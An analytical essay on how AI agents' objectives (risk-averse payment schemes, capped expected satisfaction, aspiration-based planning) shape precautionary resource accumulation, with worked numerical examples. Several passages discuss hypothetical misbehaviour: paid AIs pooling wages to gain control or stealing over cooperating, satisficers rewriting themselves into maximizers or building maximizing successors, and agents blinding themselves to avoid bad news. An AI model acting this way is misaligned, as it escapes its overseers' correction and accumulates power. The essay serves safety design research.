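In the two-period stock problem, let the agent have m units now and a normally distributed later supply with mean ȳ and variance σ². If it applies exponential utility to what it uses in each period and carries over a units, the first-order condition is

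e^(−α(m − a)) = E[e^(−α(a + y))] = e^(−α(a + ȳ) + α²σ²/2).

Taking logarithms gives

a = (m − ȳ)/2 + ασ²/4.

The first term is what the agent would carry over if the supply were certain, so the precautionary reserve is ασ²/4. This doesn't depend on m, so the exponential agent holds the same reserve at every level of wealth, whereas the log agent's reserve shrinks as the agent gets richer.

The next table shows the trade-off for an agent whose later income has a standard deviation of $100. The payments assume the same 50% chance of takeover and 51% chance of being paid.

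| Risk aversion α | Payment needed for cooperation | Precautionary reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $39 | $250 |
| 0.01 | $394 | $25 |
| 0.001 | $3,900 | $2.50 |
| 0.000001 | $3.9 million | under 1 cent |
| 0 (risk neutral) | 98% of all resources | 0 |

For any positive α, the payment multiplied by the reserve is roughly the variance, 10,000, so halving the payment doubles the reserve. The reserve also grows with the square of the standard deviation, so if that were $10,000, the agent with α = 0.01 would want a reserve of $250,000.

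The Forethought proposal applies utility to total wealth, including the present value of future payments, instead of to each period's use, so these reserves don't carry over directly. Moving a dollar from today to tomorrow at the AI's own discount rate leaves total wealth unchanged, so uncertainty alone gives the AI no reason to delay spending. It would still pay to make its wealth less uncertain. If the noise is normally distributed, the AI would pay up to ασ²/2 to remove it completely, which is $50 for α = 0.01 and a standard deviation of $100. As a precaution, it would therefore buy insurance or protective equipment instead of holding idle stock. According to the paper, training would likely produce only a loose approximation of this utility function, so a designer can't count on the AI caring only about total wealth.

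The best value of α therefore depends on which behaviour worries the designer more. Strong risk aversion has other drawbacks. At α = 0.1, the AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394, while at α = 0.01 it would cooperate. If the AI applies the same utility function to some outcome in the world, it can become extremely cautious about that outcome. In one of the paper's examples, the AI turns down a near-certainty of unlimited paperclips of the colour it wants to avoid a 1 in 100 million chance of 2,000 paperclips of the colour it dislikes.

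It may be possible to make the AI risk-averse only about its own money. According to the paper, hedge funds pay risk-averse traders in ways that make them closer to risk-neutral with the fund's money. For example, an AI with α = 0.01 could receive nothing for 0 deliveries, $28.77 for 50 and $69.31 for 100, on a schedule that makes its utility rise linearly with deliveries. It would then be indifferent between a sure 50 deliveries and an even chance of 0 or 100, but still cautious about gambling its own money.

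### Whether paid agents would save up

An AI could save its wages and gradually gain control. *Risk-Averse AIs* gives several replies to this worry. The sums are small, and AIs capable of rebelling will probably already be running companies and advising governments, so a little money would add hardly anything to their power. Developers would also probably shut down an AI they saw spending its money suspiciously, and a risk-averse AI would take that danger seriously. Such an AI would also be very reluctant to buy risky assets, so the paper says that growing its wealth and taking over gradually would be "all but impossible".

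The last reply doesn't cover safe assets, which a risk-averse agent has no reason to avoid. At the minimum wage this hardly matters, since 10 cents a day at 5% interest comes to about $7,600 after 50 years. An AI that discounts the future at 10% would also rather spend its wages than save them at 5%, much as impatience limits the cash hoard of Abel and Panageas's firm. But the paper recommends paying every running copy of an AI separately, and suggests paying tens, hundreds or thousands of times the minimum as a margin for error. A million copies at 100 times the minimum would earn $10 million a day in total. If the copies shared a goal and were patient enough to pool their wages, the sums would no longer be small, as the reply claims they are.

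The paper also accepts that its AIs would still prefer more resources to fewer, and that AIs that don't care about acquiring resources might be better. It doubts that developers could build such AIs, because resources help with almost any goal and training tasks often reward getting them.

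## Capping expected instead of realized satisfaction

A risk-neutral agent has no satiation point. A designer can give it one by capping its satisfaction at a level K, but whether the agent holds a reserve then depends on whether the cap applies to realized or expected satisfaction. Let X be the amount the agent ends up with.

- A cap on realized satisfaction makes the agent maximize E[min(X, K)]. Each possible outcome counts only up to K, and the agent averages the results.
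- A cap on expected satisfaction makes the agent maximize min(E[X], K). Every outcome counts in full toward the mean, and the mean counts only up to K.

Without uncertainty the two formulas are the same.

### The delivery example

Suppose the agent has to deliver 10 units, so K is 10. Its supply will be 0 or 20 with equal chance, and before it finds out which, it can buy r units to hold in reserve. It will end up with either r or 20 + r units.

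Under the cap on realized satisfaction, the good outcome counts as 10 whatever the reserve, and the bad outcome counts as r. For reserves up to 10 units, the agent's expected satisfaction is

½ · r + ½ · 10 = 5 + r/2.

Each reserve unit adds half a unit of satisfaction, so the agent buys 10 units if each costs less than that. It would buy none if the supply were certain to be 10, so all 10 units are a precautionary reserve.

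When the cap applies to expected satisfaction, a reserve adds nothing, because the mean, 10 + r, already reaches the cap at r = 0. Any positive cost therefore rules out a reserve.

The next table adds an agent that maximizes its chance of delivering in full and another that minimizes quadratic loss around a target of 10. By the mean–variance identity, the expected quadratic loss is r² + 100.

| Objective | r = 0 | r = 5 | r = 10 | r = 15 | Reserve if units cost very little |
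|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on realized satisfaction | 5 | 7.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cap on expected satisfaction | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Chance of delivery | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 10 |
| Quadratic loss (lower is better) | 100 | 125 | 200 | 325 | 0 |

Quadratic loss and a cap on expected satisfaction both give a reserve of zero, but an agent with quadratic loss would still pay for sensors or insurance. An agent with the cap would pay nothing for them, because its expected satisfaction has already reached the cap. It also has no reason to destroy a surplus.

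Capping expected satisfaction can even remove a firm's reason to hold cash for survival. In the earlier example, where the firm faced a cash flow of −4 or 6, the owners left 4 units in the firm because this raised its value to them from 5.4 to 5.9. If their expected satisfaction were capped at 5.4 or less, they would have no reason to leave any cash in it.

### What has to count toward the mean

The cap on expected satisfaction works in the delivery example because the surplus in the good outcome offsets the shortfall in the bad one. This requires X to be the number of units the agent has. If X were the number of units delivered, it could never exceed 10, and its mean would be 5 + r/2 even without a cap. An agent with a cap of 10 on that mean would buy 10 units, just as it would with a cap on realized satisfaction.

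A lower cap reduces this reserve but may not remove it. If the agent needs a mean of 8 units delivered, it buys 6. It would buy none with a certain supply of 10, so the 6 units are precautionary. The reserve disappears only if the cap is 5 or less.

Many tasks have this form, because they either succeed or fail. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an encyclopedia article on AI alignment, gives the example of an AI that has to paint one car pink. Its utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Like Bostrom's paperclip maker, the AI may go to extreme lengths to make sure that a car is pink. If any plan with an expected utility of 0.95 is good enough, the AI can stop at a 95% chance of success, but it will still acquire whatever it needs to reach that chance.

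### Where the reserve comes from

Under a cap on realized satisfaction, marginal utility is 1 below K and 0 from K upward. An extra unit in reserve is therefore worth the probability that the agent would end up below K without it. If the agent's supply were certain to equal its mean, the extra unit would be worth 1 if the mean outcome was below K and 0 otherwise.

Uncertainty can therefore raise the value of a reserve unit only when the mean outcome is at or above K, and lower it only when the mean is below K. Suppose the agent still has to deliver 10, but the supply is 0 or 16, with a mean of 8. A reserve unit is then worth ½ up to r = 10.

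| Cost of a unit | Bought if supply is surely 8 | Bought if supply is 0 or 16 | Precautionary reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

At a cost of 0.6, the agent doesn't buy the 2 units it would have bought under certainty, because half the time it wouldn't need them. At 0.4, it keeps buying after its mean outcome passes 10, where it would have stopped if the supply were certain.

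As in the newsvendor problem, the cost of a unit determines how large a chance of falling short the agent accepts. At a cost of 0.01, it accepts a 1% chance.

Under a cap on expected satisfaction, one more unit is worth 1 if the mean is below K and 0 otherwise, whatever the spread. These are the same values as under certainty, so the precautionary reserve is zero on both sides of the cap.

Bostrom's paperclip maker, with its order for 32 sound clips, illustrates the difference. Suppose each clip costs 0.01. The maker produces 41 clips if realized satisfaction is capped at 32. If the expected number of sound clips is capped at 32 instead, it produces only 36, the same number as under certainty, and fills the order 71% of the time.

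### What the agent gives up

At r = 0 in the delivery example, the agent fails half the time, and its objective does not penalize this. The agent is just as willing to accept far worse gambles.

| Prospect | Cap of 10 on expected satisfaction | Cap of 10 on realized satisfaction | Chance of delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units for sure | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 0 or 20 with equal chance | 10 | 5 | 50% |
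| 1,000 with a 1% chance, otherwise 0 | 10 | 0.1 | 1% |
| −1,000 or 1,020 with equal chance | 10 | −495 | 50% |

The case in the last row is possible if X can be negative, for example because it includes damage the agent causes. The cap limits how much the agent benefits from a higher mean, but a large enough possible gain can still offset a possible loss of any size.

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes an agent of this sort with a target of 9 paperclips, which is satisfied once it is 90% sure that it has built ten. A commenter noted that a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips would satisfy it equally well, since the mean is 10. Capping each outcome at 9 would make that gamble almost worthless.

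*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, by the philosophers Beckstead and Thomas, calls a theory reckless if, for any sure payoff and any chance, however tiny, it prefers that chance of some large enough finite prize to the sure payoff. A risk-neutral agent is reckless. Capping its expectation at 10 leaves it reckless only when the sure payoff is below 10. It still prefers a one-in-a-billion chance of 10 billion units to 9 units for sure, but a gamble can at most tie with 10 units for sure.

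That makes the agent very sensitive to errors about rare, large outcomes. If the 1% prize were really 500 units instead of 1,000, the mean would be 5, and the agent would have stopped preparing halfway to its cap.

The agent still accumulates whenever its mean falls below the cap. If the supply is 0 or 12, the mean is 6, and the agent buys 4 units as long as each costs less than 1. It would buy the same 4 units if the supply were certain to be 6, so the purchase isn't precautionary. The purchase also doesn't make delivery more likely, because the agent ends up with 4 or 16 units and still fails half the time.

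If the agent cannot reach the cap, it maximizes its mean like any risk-neutral agent. The earlier coin bet doubles the stake 51% of the time. An agent with 10 units, ten rounds and a cap of 12 could reach a mean of 12 by betting 92% of its holdings every round, but more than half the time it would end with less than a thousandth of a unit.

The designer can raise the cap to improve the chance of delivery, much like adding a margin to a quadratic target. In the original example, a cap of 20 makes the agent hold 10 units, and delivery never fails. But the designer has to know how much is needed. With a cap of 15, the agent buys 5 units, and delivery fails as often as if it had bought none.

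### Breaking ties above the cap

Once the mean reaches the cap, the agent is indifferent among all the plans that keep it there. A cost settles the matter only if it sits outside the cap. Suppose the supply is 0 or 40, with a mean of 20, and each reserve unit costs 1.5. If the objective is min(E[X], 10) − 1.5r, the agent buys nothing. If the designer subtracts the cost first, the objective becomes

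min(20 + r − 1.5r, 10),

which equals 10 for every reserve from 0 to 20. The agent is then indifferent between holding nothing and spending 30 on a reserve it doesn't need. Any expected surplus becomes a budget that it can spend on anything.

When the agent can't decide between options by cost, it needs a tie-break, and choosing one is hard. A random choice isn't neutral, because if reserve units are free and the agent picks a whole number from 0 to 100 at random, it holds 50 on average.

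*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a more general version of this problem. It considers a satisficer, an agent that chooses at random among all options whose expected utility reaches a threshold. In one example, there are three outcomes, worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the threshold is 3. Two of the outcomes lie down one path and the third down another. The agent is equally likely to take either path in four of the six possible orders, and always takes the path with two outcomes in the other two. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also finds that satisficing agents tend to favour larger sets of options. If having more resources keeps more outcomes open, choosing at random among acceptable options tends to favour having more resources.

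Other tie-breaks have problems of their own:

| Tie-break | Reserve in the delivery example, with free units | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Highest chance of delivery | 10 or more | The precautionary reserve returns |
| Smallest variance | Any amount, since r doesn't change the variance | The agent buys sensors and insurance as long as they help and the mean stays at the cap |
| Fewest resources used | 0 | The agent takes the cheapest acceptable gamble |

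A designer who wants to prevent accumulation would naturally have the agent use the fewest resources, but the agent then minimizes resource use as hard as it can. If delivering 10 units with certainty uses 1 unit of resources and a 1% chance of delivering 1,000 units uses 0.9, the agent takes the gamble and fails 99% of the time. Arbital raises a similar concern about an AI that tries to drive its side effects as close to zero as possible. Requiring a minimum chance of delivery would prevent the worst of these gambles, but the agent would then hold a reserve to meet that requirement.

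### Whether the agent would turn itself into a maximizer

A satisficer is also indifferent to whether a plan changes the satisficer itself, as long as the plan reaches its threshold. Armstrong points out that an agent maximizing the same utility function U always takes the decision with the highest expected U, so expected U is at least as high with the maximizer as with the satisficer. If a satisficer has any plan that reaches its threshold, it can therefore also reach the threshold by rewriting itself as a maximizer. For software that can modify itself, the rewrite may be easier than the original plan.

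The argument shows that the rewrite is acceptable to the satisficer, but it doesn't establish the stronger claim in the post's title, that the satisficer wants it. One commenter asked why an agent already doing well enough wouldn't be satisfied to stay as it was. The reply was that becoming a maximizer would in itself meet the threshold, while staying a satisficer might not.

The commenter BruceyB then gave a case where the rewrite is the only acceptable option. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those, she gets 10. Sally knows that after a win she would accept the 9, because they meet her target. Her expectation is ½ · 8 + ½ · 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would hold out for the 10, and her expectation would be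 ½ · 8 + ½ · 10 = 9.

Other commenters replied that Sally doesn't need to rewrite herself if she can choose a whole strategy in advance and stick to it, because she could plan to refuse the 9. Armstrong took this to mean that such an agent would already behave as a maximizer in many situations. That seems too strong. Sally has to act like a maximizer here because only one strategy reaches 9. One commenter pointed out that with a target of 8.5, accepting the first offer would also be good enough, and her tie-break would decide between them.

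A commenter also objected that the cap should be part of what the agent values. If the agent values the expected number of paperclips, capped at 9, it is indifferent about becoming a maximizer. If it instead assigns a value of 1 when the expected number is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise, it has a reason not to become one, because a maximizer would push the expected number above 11. Armstrong replied that this was just a maximizer with a bounded utility function. That would be true if the cap applied to each outcome, but the commenter's formulas apply to the expected number, and they rank gambles in a way that no utility function can reproduce.

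An agent that caps realized satisfaction at 10 units has a reason to protect its cap. Without the cap, it would maximize X and trade a sure 10 units for a 1% chance of 2,000, a gamble that the capped agent values at only 0.1. An agent that caps expected satisfaction at 10 is indifferent to this trade, because both options reach the cap. Capping the expectation therefore removes the precautionary reserve, but it also leaves the agent with no reason to keep the cap.

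A penalty outside the cap can supply the missing reason, but only if it covers everything the agent's successor would acquire. If it covers only what the agent itself acquires, the agent can favor building a successor that takes few resources to build but acquires many. Preventing a complete rewrite isn't enough either. According to Arbital, an agent's reasoning includes many points where taking the best option is as easy as taking a good enough one, and a satisficer's objective doesn't rule out adding a maximizing step at any of them. It also doesn't rule out building a separate maximizer.

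### The independence axiom

Sally's trouble comes from a property of the capped expectation itself. Standard expected utility theory assumes the independence axiom, which requires an agent that is indifferent between two prospects to remain indifferent when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third.

With a cap of 10 on the expectation, 10 units for sure and 20 units for sure tie, since both count as 10. Now mix each of them equally with 0:

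- An even chance of 10 or 0 has a mean of 5 and counts as 5.
- An even chance of 20 or 0 has a mean of 10 and counts as 10.

The agent now strictly prefers the prospect with the 20, which violates the axiom.

No utility function v describes this agent. Its indifference between 10 and 20 would require v(10) = v(20), which would make ½v(10) + ½v(0) equal to ½v(20) + ½v(0), but the agent isn't indifferent between those two mixtures. The test based on the sign of u‴ therefore doesn't apply, and a designer has to solve the problem with and without uncertainty instead.

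The agent's preferences change when it learns something. Suppose it will get 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing otherwise. Before the toss, it would give up almost 5 units of satisfaction to raise the prize to 20. After heads, it doesn't care whether it has 10 or 20, so it would trade the 20 back for 10 plus a tiny extra amount. Someone who made both trades with it would gain nearly 5 units when the coin landed heads. If it landed tails, they would keep the nearly 5 units without having to supply anything.

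Sally is in the same position. She is indifferent between 9 and 10 paperclips, but an even chance of 8 or 10 is enough for her, while an even chance of 8 or 9 is not. She can rewrite herself to stop her later self from trading away the 10 paperclips her earlier self needed.

### Applying the cap again after bad luck

In the delivery example, the agent buys nothing at first because the mean supply is 10. If the supply turns out to be 0, the mean falls to 0. If the designer then applies the cap again, the agent immediately tries to get 10 units and buys them at any price below 1. Otherwise, the agent keeps to its original plan and the delivery fails.

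*Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* (Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues, 2010) studies the same difficulty for a controller that must keep the mean of some final quantity within a limit. The paper calls a series of problems time consistent if the plan that was best at the start remains best when the controller solves the problem again later. Minimizing an ordinary expected cost is time consistent. Time consistency fails when the controller also faces a limit on a mean and uses the same limit each time, which the paper describes as a "(naive) modelling choice". The original limit applied to an average over good and bad luck, so once the controller knows which it has had, the same limit imposes a different constraint. A cap on realized satisfaction avoids the problem because the objective is still an ordinary expectation.

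Reapplying the cap makes the agent accumulate late instead of early. Waiting can be cheaper because half the time the agent needs no reserve. But supplies often cost more just after they fail. If a unit costs 0.3 beforehand and 0.9 afterwards, buying a reserve of 10 early costs 3, while waiting costs 9 half the time, or 4.5 on average. Waiting is cheaper on average only if the late price is less than twice the early one.

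With repeated checks, the agent also ends up with more than the cap on average. Suppose the supply comes in two batches, each equally likely to be 0 or 10, and the agent tops up its expected total to 10 after each batch.

| First batch | Second batch | Bought after first | Bought after second | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
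| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The average total is 13.75, although the cap and the mean supply are both 10. This happens because the agent buys more after bad luck but doesn't give anything back after good luck. If both batches were certain to be 5, it would never buy anything. Uncertainty therefore adds 3.75 units to its average stock, which is a precautionary reserve in another form. A tester who measured the stock only before the first batch arrived would miss this reserve.

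An agent that foresees its own late purchases may bring them forward. In the single-supply example with prices of 0.3 and 0.9, suppose the agent counts its later costs when it makes its first decision. Each unit it buys early saves it 0.45 on average, so it buys all 10 in advance, the same reserve as under the cap on realized satisfaction. It would do better by binding itself not to buy after bad news, because its mean is already 10 and it loses nothing by doing nothing. It would give up as much as 3 units of satisfaction for a way to do that, which gives it another reason to modify itself.

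One possible fix is to require that the expectation never fall below the cap, whatever the agent learns. A commenter on Armstrong's post warned that such an agent would blind itself or switch itself off, since it could then receive no bad news. In the delivery example, the agent could meet the requirement by holding 10 units from the start or by never checking its supply, and not checking takes less effort.

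The agent's plans stay consistent if the required mean changes with the random outcome. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara, 2022) shows that a controller can restore time consistency by tracking the constraint's level as an extra variable. In the delivery example, the required mean would drop to 0 after a supply of 0 and rise to 20 after a supply of 20, so it still averages 10. The agent then buys nothing early or late, and accepts the failed delivery as part of its plan.

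## Planning to meet an expected target

A planning method from SatisfIA, a project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, is also based on lowering the required mean after bad luck and raising it after good luck. SatisfIA describes goals as aspirations, which are desired ranges for certain quantities, and gives the agent no function to maximize. *Formal framework, basic algorithm* (Heitzig, Dima and Fischer, 2024) presents the simplest version, in which the agent must make the expected total of one quantity equal a single number, so an expected total above that number is as much a failure as one below it.

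### One quantity, step by step

Their example is a household robot that shops for apples. It can walk to the market and be sure of arriving, take a bus that has a 2/3 chance of getting there in time, or stay at home. At the market it buys either one or two packs of three apples. The robot first works backward from the end of the day to find the lowest and highest mean number of apples it could get from each position with each action.

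| Position or action | Lowest mean | Highest mean |
|---|---|---|
| At the market | 3 | 6 |
| Walk | 3 | 6 |
| Take the bus | 2 | 4 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| At home, before choosing | 0 | 6 |

Suppose the aspiration is 2.5 apples. The agent then repeats four steps until the day ends:

1. It gives each action a target, as close to the current aspiration as the action's range allows. Here the targets are 3 for walking, 2.5 for the bus and 0 for staying at home.
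2. It picks one action with a target at or below the aspiration and one with a target at or above it.
3. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average of their targets equal the aspiration.
4. It acts, sees where it ends up, and sets a new aspiration. If the action's target was a fraction λ of the way up the action's range, the new aspiration is the same fraction of the way up the new position's range.

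If the robot picks staying at home and walking, it walks with probability 5/6 and then buys one pack, for an average of 5/6 · 3 = 2.5 apples. If it picks staying at home and the bus, it always takes the bus, because the bus's target already equals the aspiration of 2.5. This target is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so λ is 1/4. If the robot reaches the market, it aims for 3.75 apples and buys a second pack with probability 1/4. If the bus is late, the robot's aspiration drops to 0. The average is still 2/3 · 3.75 + 1/3 · 0 = 2.5.

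The average survives because the two ends of an action's range are themselves averages over the positions it can lead to. Let an action have the range L to H, and let it lead to position i with probability pᵢ, where the range is Lᵢ to Hᵢ. If nothing is gained or lost on the way,

Σ pᵢ(Lᵢ + λ(Hᵢ − Lᵢ)) = L + λ(H − L),

which is the action's target. By applying this argument backward from the last step, Heitzig and colleagues prove that the expected total equals the aspiration whenever the aspiration lies within the starting range.

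### After bad luck

A robot whose bus is late has no other way to get apples, so it has to lower its aspiration. The same rule lowers the aspiration even when the agent could still make up the shortfall. In the delivery example, the supply is 0 or 20 with equal probability. Suppose the agent can buy up to 10 units after learning the supply but can't discard any.

| | Range | Aspiration, starting from 10 | Aspiration, starting from 12 |
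|---|---|---|---|
| Before the supply arrives | 10 to 20 | 10 | 12 |
| After a supply of 0 | 0 to 10 | 0 | 2 |
| After a supply of 20 | 20 to 30 | 20 | 22 |

With an aspiration of 10, the agent again buys nothing when the supply is 0, whereas an agent that reapplied a cap would buy 10 units. With an aspiration of 12, it buys 2 units whether the supply is 0 or 20, so it ends up with either 2 or 22. Someone who needed 12 units would find both totals odd, but they average 12.

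If the agent can't discard anything, its average purchase equals the aspiration minus the mean supply. A wider spread in supply doesn't change this average, so the average precautionary reserve is zero. An exact aspiration is stricter than the capped objective min(E[X], K), which leaves the agent indifferent to any expected surplus above K. If the aspiration is exactly 10 and the mean is already 10, buying 10 reserve units would raise the mean to 20 and miss the target.

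The risk of overshooting also gives the agent a reason not to become a maximizer, as it did for the commenter's agent with a range of 8 to 11 paperclips. In *Informal introduction*, Jacobs, Heitzig and colleagues (2024) consider a rule against causing other agents to maximize but leave it outside the project's scope.

The user can still ask for a buffer. In the apple example, the household eats 21 apples a week and wants about 5 left over for hard times. If it has x apples, it sets the aspiration to 21 + (5 − x). Like the margin in a quadratic target, this buffer doesn't grow if the market becomes less reliable. A shortfall of 3 apples on one trip raises the next aspiration by 3, and a surplus of 3 lowers it by 3, so these corrections don't push the average stock upward as a reapplied cap does.

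### Ranges and several quantities

An exact target is very restrictive, so the group also allows a range. With an aspiration of 10 to 12 in the delivery example, the agent may buy up to 2 units on average, depending on other considerations. Uncertainty could now raise this average from 0 to 2, so the top of the range limits the average reserve. If the range extends to the highest mean the agent can reach, the agent starts out as a satisficer, and this limit disappears.

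*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities. Its example is buying 10 apples or oranges in any combination, for at most one euro each. The aspiration is a set of acceptable combinations of expected values. This set must be convex, meaning any average of two acceptable combinations is also acceptable.

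The combinations an agent can reach may form a complicated shape, so the algorithm replaces it with a simpler shape inside it, called a reference simplex. This is a triangle for two quantities and a pyramid with four corners for three. Each corner is the expected result of one reference policy, where a policy is a complete rule for choosing actions. With d quantities, the algorithm needs d + 1 reference policies.

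Suppose a shopper cares about how many apples it buys and how many euros it spends. Its three reference policies are to buy nothing, to buy six apples at a cheap stall, and to buy six at an expensive one. Prices are equally likely to be low or high.

| | Buy nothing | Cheap stall | Expensive stall | Aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before prices are known | 0 apples, €0 | 6 apples, €3 | 6 apples, €9 | 4 apples, €3 |
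| Low prices | 0 apples, €0 | 6 apples, €2 | 6 apples, €6 | 4 apples, €2 |
| High prices | 0 apples, €0 | 6 apples, €4 | 6 apples, €12 | 4 apples, €4 |

The first aspiration is a weighted average of the three corners, with weights 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. When the agent learns the prices, it applies the same weights to the new corners. This extends the rule of keeping λ fixed to several quantities. If prices turn out to be high, the agent accepts spending €4 instead of buying fewer apples to bring spending back to €3.

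When the aspiration is a set instead of a point, the algorithm moves a copy of the set into the new simplex and shrinks it if it doesn't fit. To choose an action, the agent selects one candidate freely from all its actions and, for each corner, one that leans toward that corner. It then gives the free candidate as much probability as it can while keeping the average inside the aspiration set.

Dima and colleagues prove that the expected totals fall inside the aspiration set if that set overlaps the first reference simplex. For any reachable aspiration, some choice of reference policies makes the two overlap. Once those policies are known, preparing for a task takes time proportional to the number of possible combinations of state, action and next state. If the aspiration set is a simplex, choosing an action takes time proportional to the number of actions times d⁴ times a factor for numerical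 precision.

They have no such proof for finding the reference policies, so they tested the search on random decision trees with ten steps, two actions at each step and two possible results of each action. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of quantities, d, from 1 to 8. The average number of policies tried was always below 2d + 1, the number expected if each new policy's result lay in a random direction from the target. This is decent evidence that the search takes little computation on random trees, but real tasks are more structured. The test also measured only computing effort, not how safely the agents behaved.

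### What the guarantee assumes

The proofs require a finite environment in which the agent always knows its current state and the probability of every result. The environment must also be acyclic, meaning the agent can never return to an earlier state. If the task has an end, including the time in each state's description ensures this.

Knowing the probabilities is the hardest requirement to meet. If the robot believes its bus has a two-thirds chance of arriving in time but the true chance is one half, it aims for 3.75 apples at the market and gets an average of 1.9 instead of 2.5.

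The group began with agents that learn from experience. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* reports promising early results in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with random payoffs. According to Jacobs and colleagues, the learning algorithms then caused difficulties largely unrelated to aspirations, so the project switched to planning with a known model. Dima and colleagues say preliminary experiments with a single quantity suggest that learning the ranges is workable.

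### Many policies with the same mean

The apple robot can meet its aspiration of 2.5 in very different ways.

| Policy | Chance of 0 apples | Chance of 3 | Chance of 6 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk with probability 5/6 and buy one pack, otherwise stay at home | 17% | 83% | 0% | 1.25 |
| Take the bus and aim for 3.75 at the market | 33% | 50% | 17% | 4.25 |
| Get as many apples as possible with probability 5/12, otherwise as few as possible | 58% | 0% | 42% | 8.75 |

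Heitzig and colleagues use the last policy to show that every aspiration within the range is achievable, but they warn against using it. An agent asked to restore the climate to its pre-industrial state could meet the target for mean temperature by randomizing between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect.

Heitzig and colleagues' own algorithm is more moderate, but it can still lead to extremes. When an aspiration lies outside an action's range, the action's target is one end of that range. If the agent takes that action, it behaves like a maximizer or a minimizer from then on. For example, the robot that walks with an aspiration of 2.5 buys as few apples as the market allows. They suggest computing the ranges from two more moderate policies instead of the extreme ones.

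Many policies meet the same aspiration, so the group adds safety and performance criteria to choose among them. Some of these criteria again give the agent a reason to accumulate.

### Criteria that bring reserves back

Dima and colleagues propose low variance of the total as one criterion. For the apple robot, this favours walking over taking the bus, and the robot would accept a longer trip to make its result less variable. More generally, the agent has the same reason as the quadratic agent to spend resources on insurance and control.

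Variance can also bring back idle stock if the agent can discard units. Suppose the delivery agent has an aspiration of 10 and buys r units before it learns the supply, and can later discard any amount. It can then end up with anything from 0 to r units after a supply of 0, and from 0 to 20 + r after a supply of 20. The rule for passing on aspirations gives these results:

| Reserve bought | Kept after a supply of 0 | Kept after a supply of 20 | Variance |
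|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 10 | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| 30 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| 90 | 9 | 11 | 1 |

The mean is 10 in every row, so the aspiration doesn't limit the reserve. Variance keeps falling as the reserve grows, so if units are free, an agent that minimizes variance never stops adding to its reserve. If a unit of reserve counts as much against a policy as a unit of variance, the agent buys about 17 units. If the supply were certain to be 10, the variance would be zero without any reserve, so all 17 units are precautionary.

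Part of the problem is the proportional rule, which makes the agent discard units even after a supply of 0. The general scheme in Dima and colleagues' paper allows any new aspirations that keep the average within the target. With a reserve of 10, the agent could aim for 10 units after either supply and have no variance. It would then have no reason to buy more than 10, but that reserve is still as large as the one the cap on realized satisfaction produces.

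Another criterion is "disordering potential", the maximum unpredictability the agent could give the future if it tried, measured by Shannon entropy. An agent that can discard any number of its 10 spare units has 11 possible results, or about 3.5 bits of entropy. Without the spare units it has one result and no entropy, so this criterion discourages idle stock. But the measure also includes randomness from the environment. If a coin toss affects the final result, removing it lowers the measure by 1 bit, so the agent may still benefit from devices that make the world more predictable.

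Dima and colleagues also suggest staying close to a default policy, perhaps one learned from people, in which case the agent would copy those people's precautions. If the default is to buy the 10 reserve units 90% of the time, always buying them gives a divergence of 0.11, while never buying them gives 2.3. They also suggest that an agent with an imperfect model should seek information. This gives the agent an even more direct reason to take precautions, since it rewards buying sensors.

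Dima and colleagues would use the criteria only to make some actions more likely than others, to avoid creating a new objective for the agent to push to the extreme. This weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. Suppose the delivery agent can buy 0, 10 or 30 units and chooses each with probability proportional to e^(−0.05 × variance). It buys 30 units 71% of the time, and its average reserve is 24 units, compared with 13 if it ignored variance and chose each amount with equal probability.

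A better remedy is to count purchases as a second quantity and limit them in the aspiration, for example to an average of no more than 2 units. This works whichever criterion breaks the ties. But the limit applies only to the mean, so the agent could still buy 30 units one time in fifteen. Anything the designer doesn't count, such as the sensors, remains unlimited.

Even without a safety criterion, an agent can end up holding a reserve, depending on which quantity its target applies to. Dima and colleagues allow aspirations about the probability of an event. Requiring a certain chance of success makes the agent hold a reserve, as it does when added to a cap on expected satisfaction. For a 90% chance of delivery, the agent has to buy 10 reserve units with probability 0.8, so its average reserve is 8 units.

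### How the programme has changed since 2025

Jacobs and colleagues took as a working hypothesis that nobody should let a very capable AI maximize any function of the state of the world. Heitzig has since worked with Ram Potham, an independent researcher, on an agent that comes close to maximizing such a function. The agent in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) favours actions that increase people's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. The maximization is "soft" in that the agent is more likely to choose better actions but not certain to, because the measure may leave out something important about power.

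The new objective rewards certainty. If someone can reach any one of k goals for sure, their power is log₂ k bits. More generally, the agent squares the probability of achieving each goal, adds up the squares and takes the base-2 logarithm. A choice between two certain results is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible results, is worth 0 bits, because 4 · (½)² = 1 and log₂ 1 = 0.

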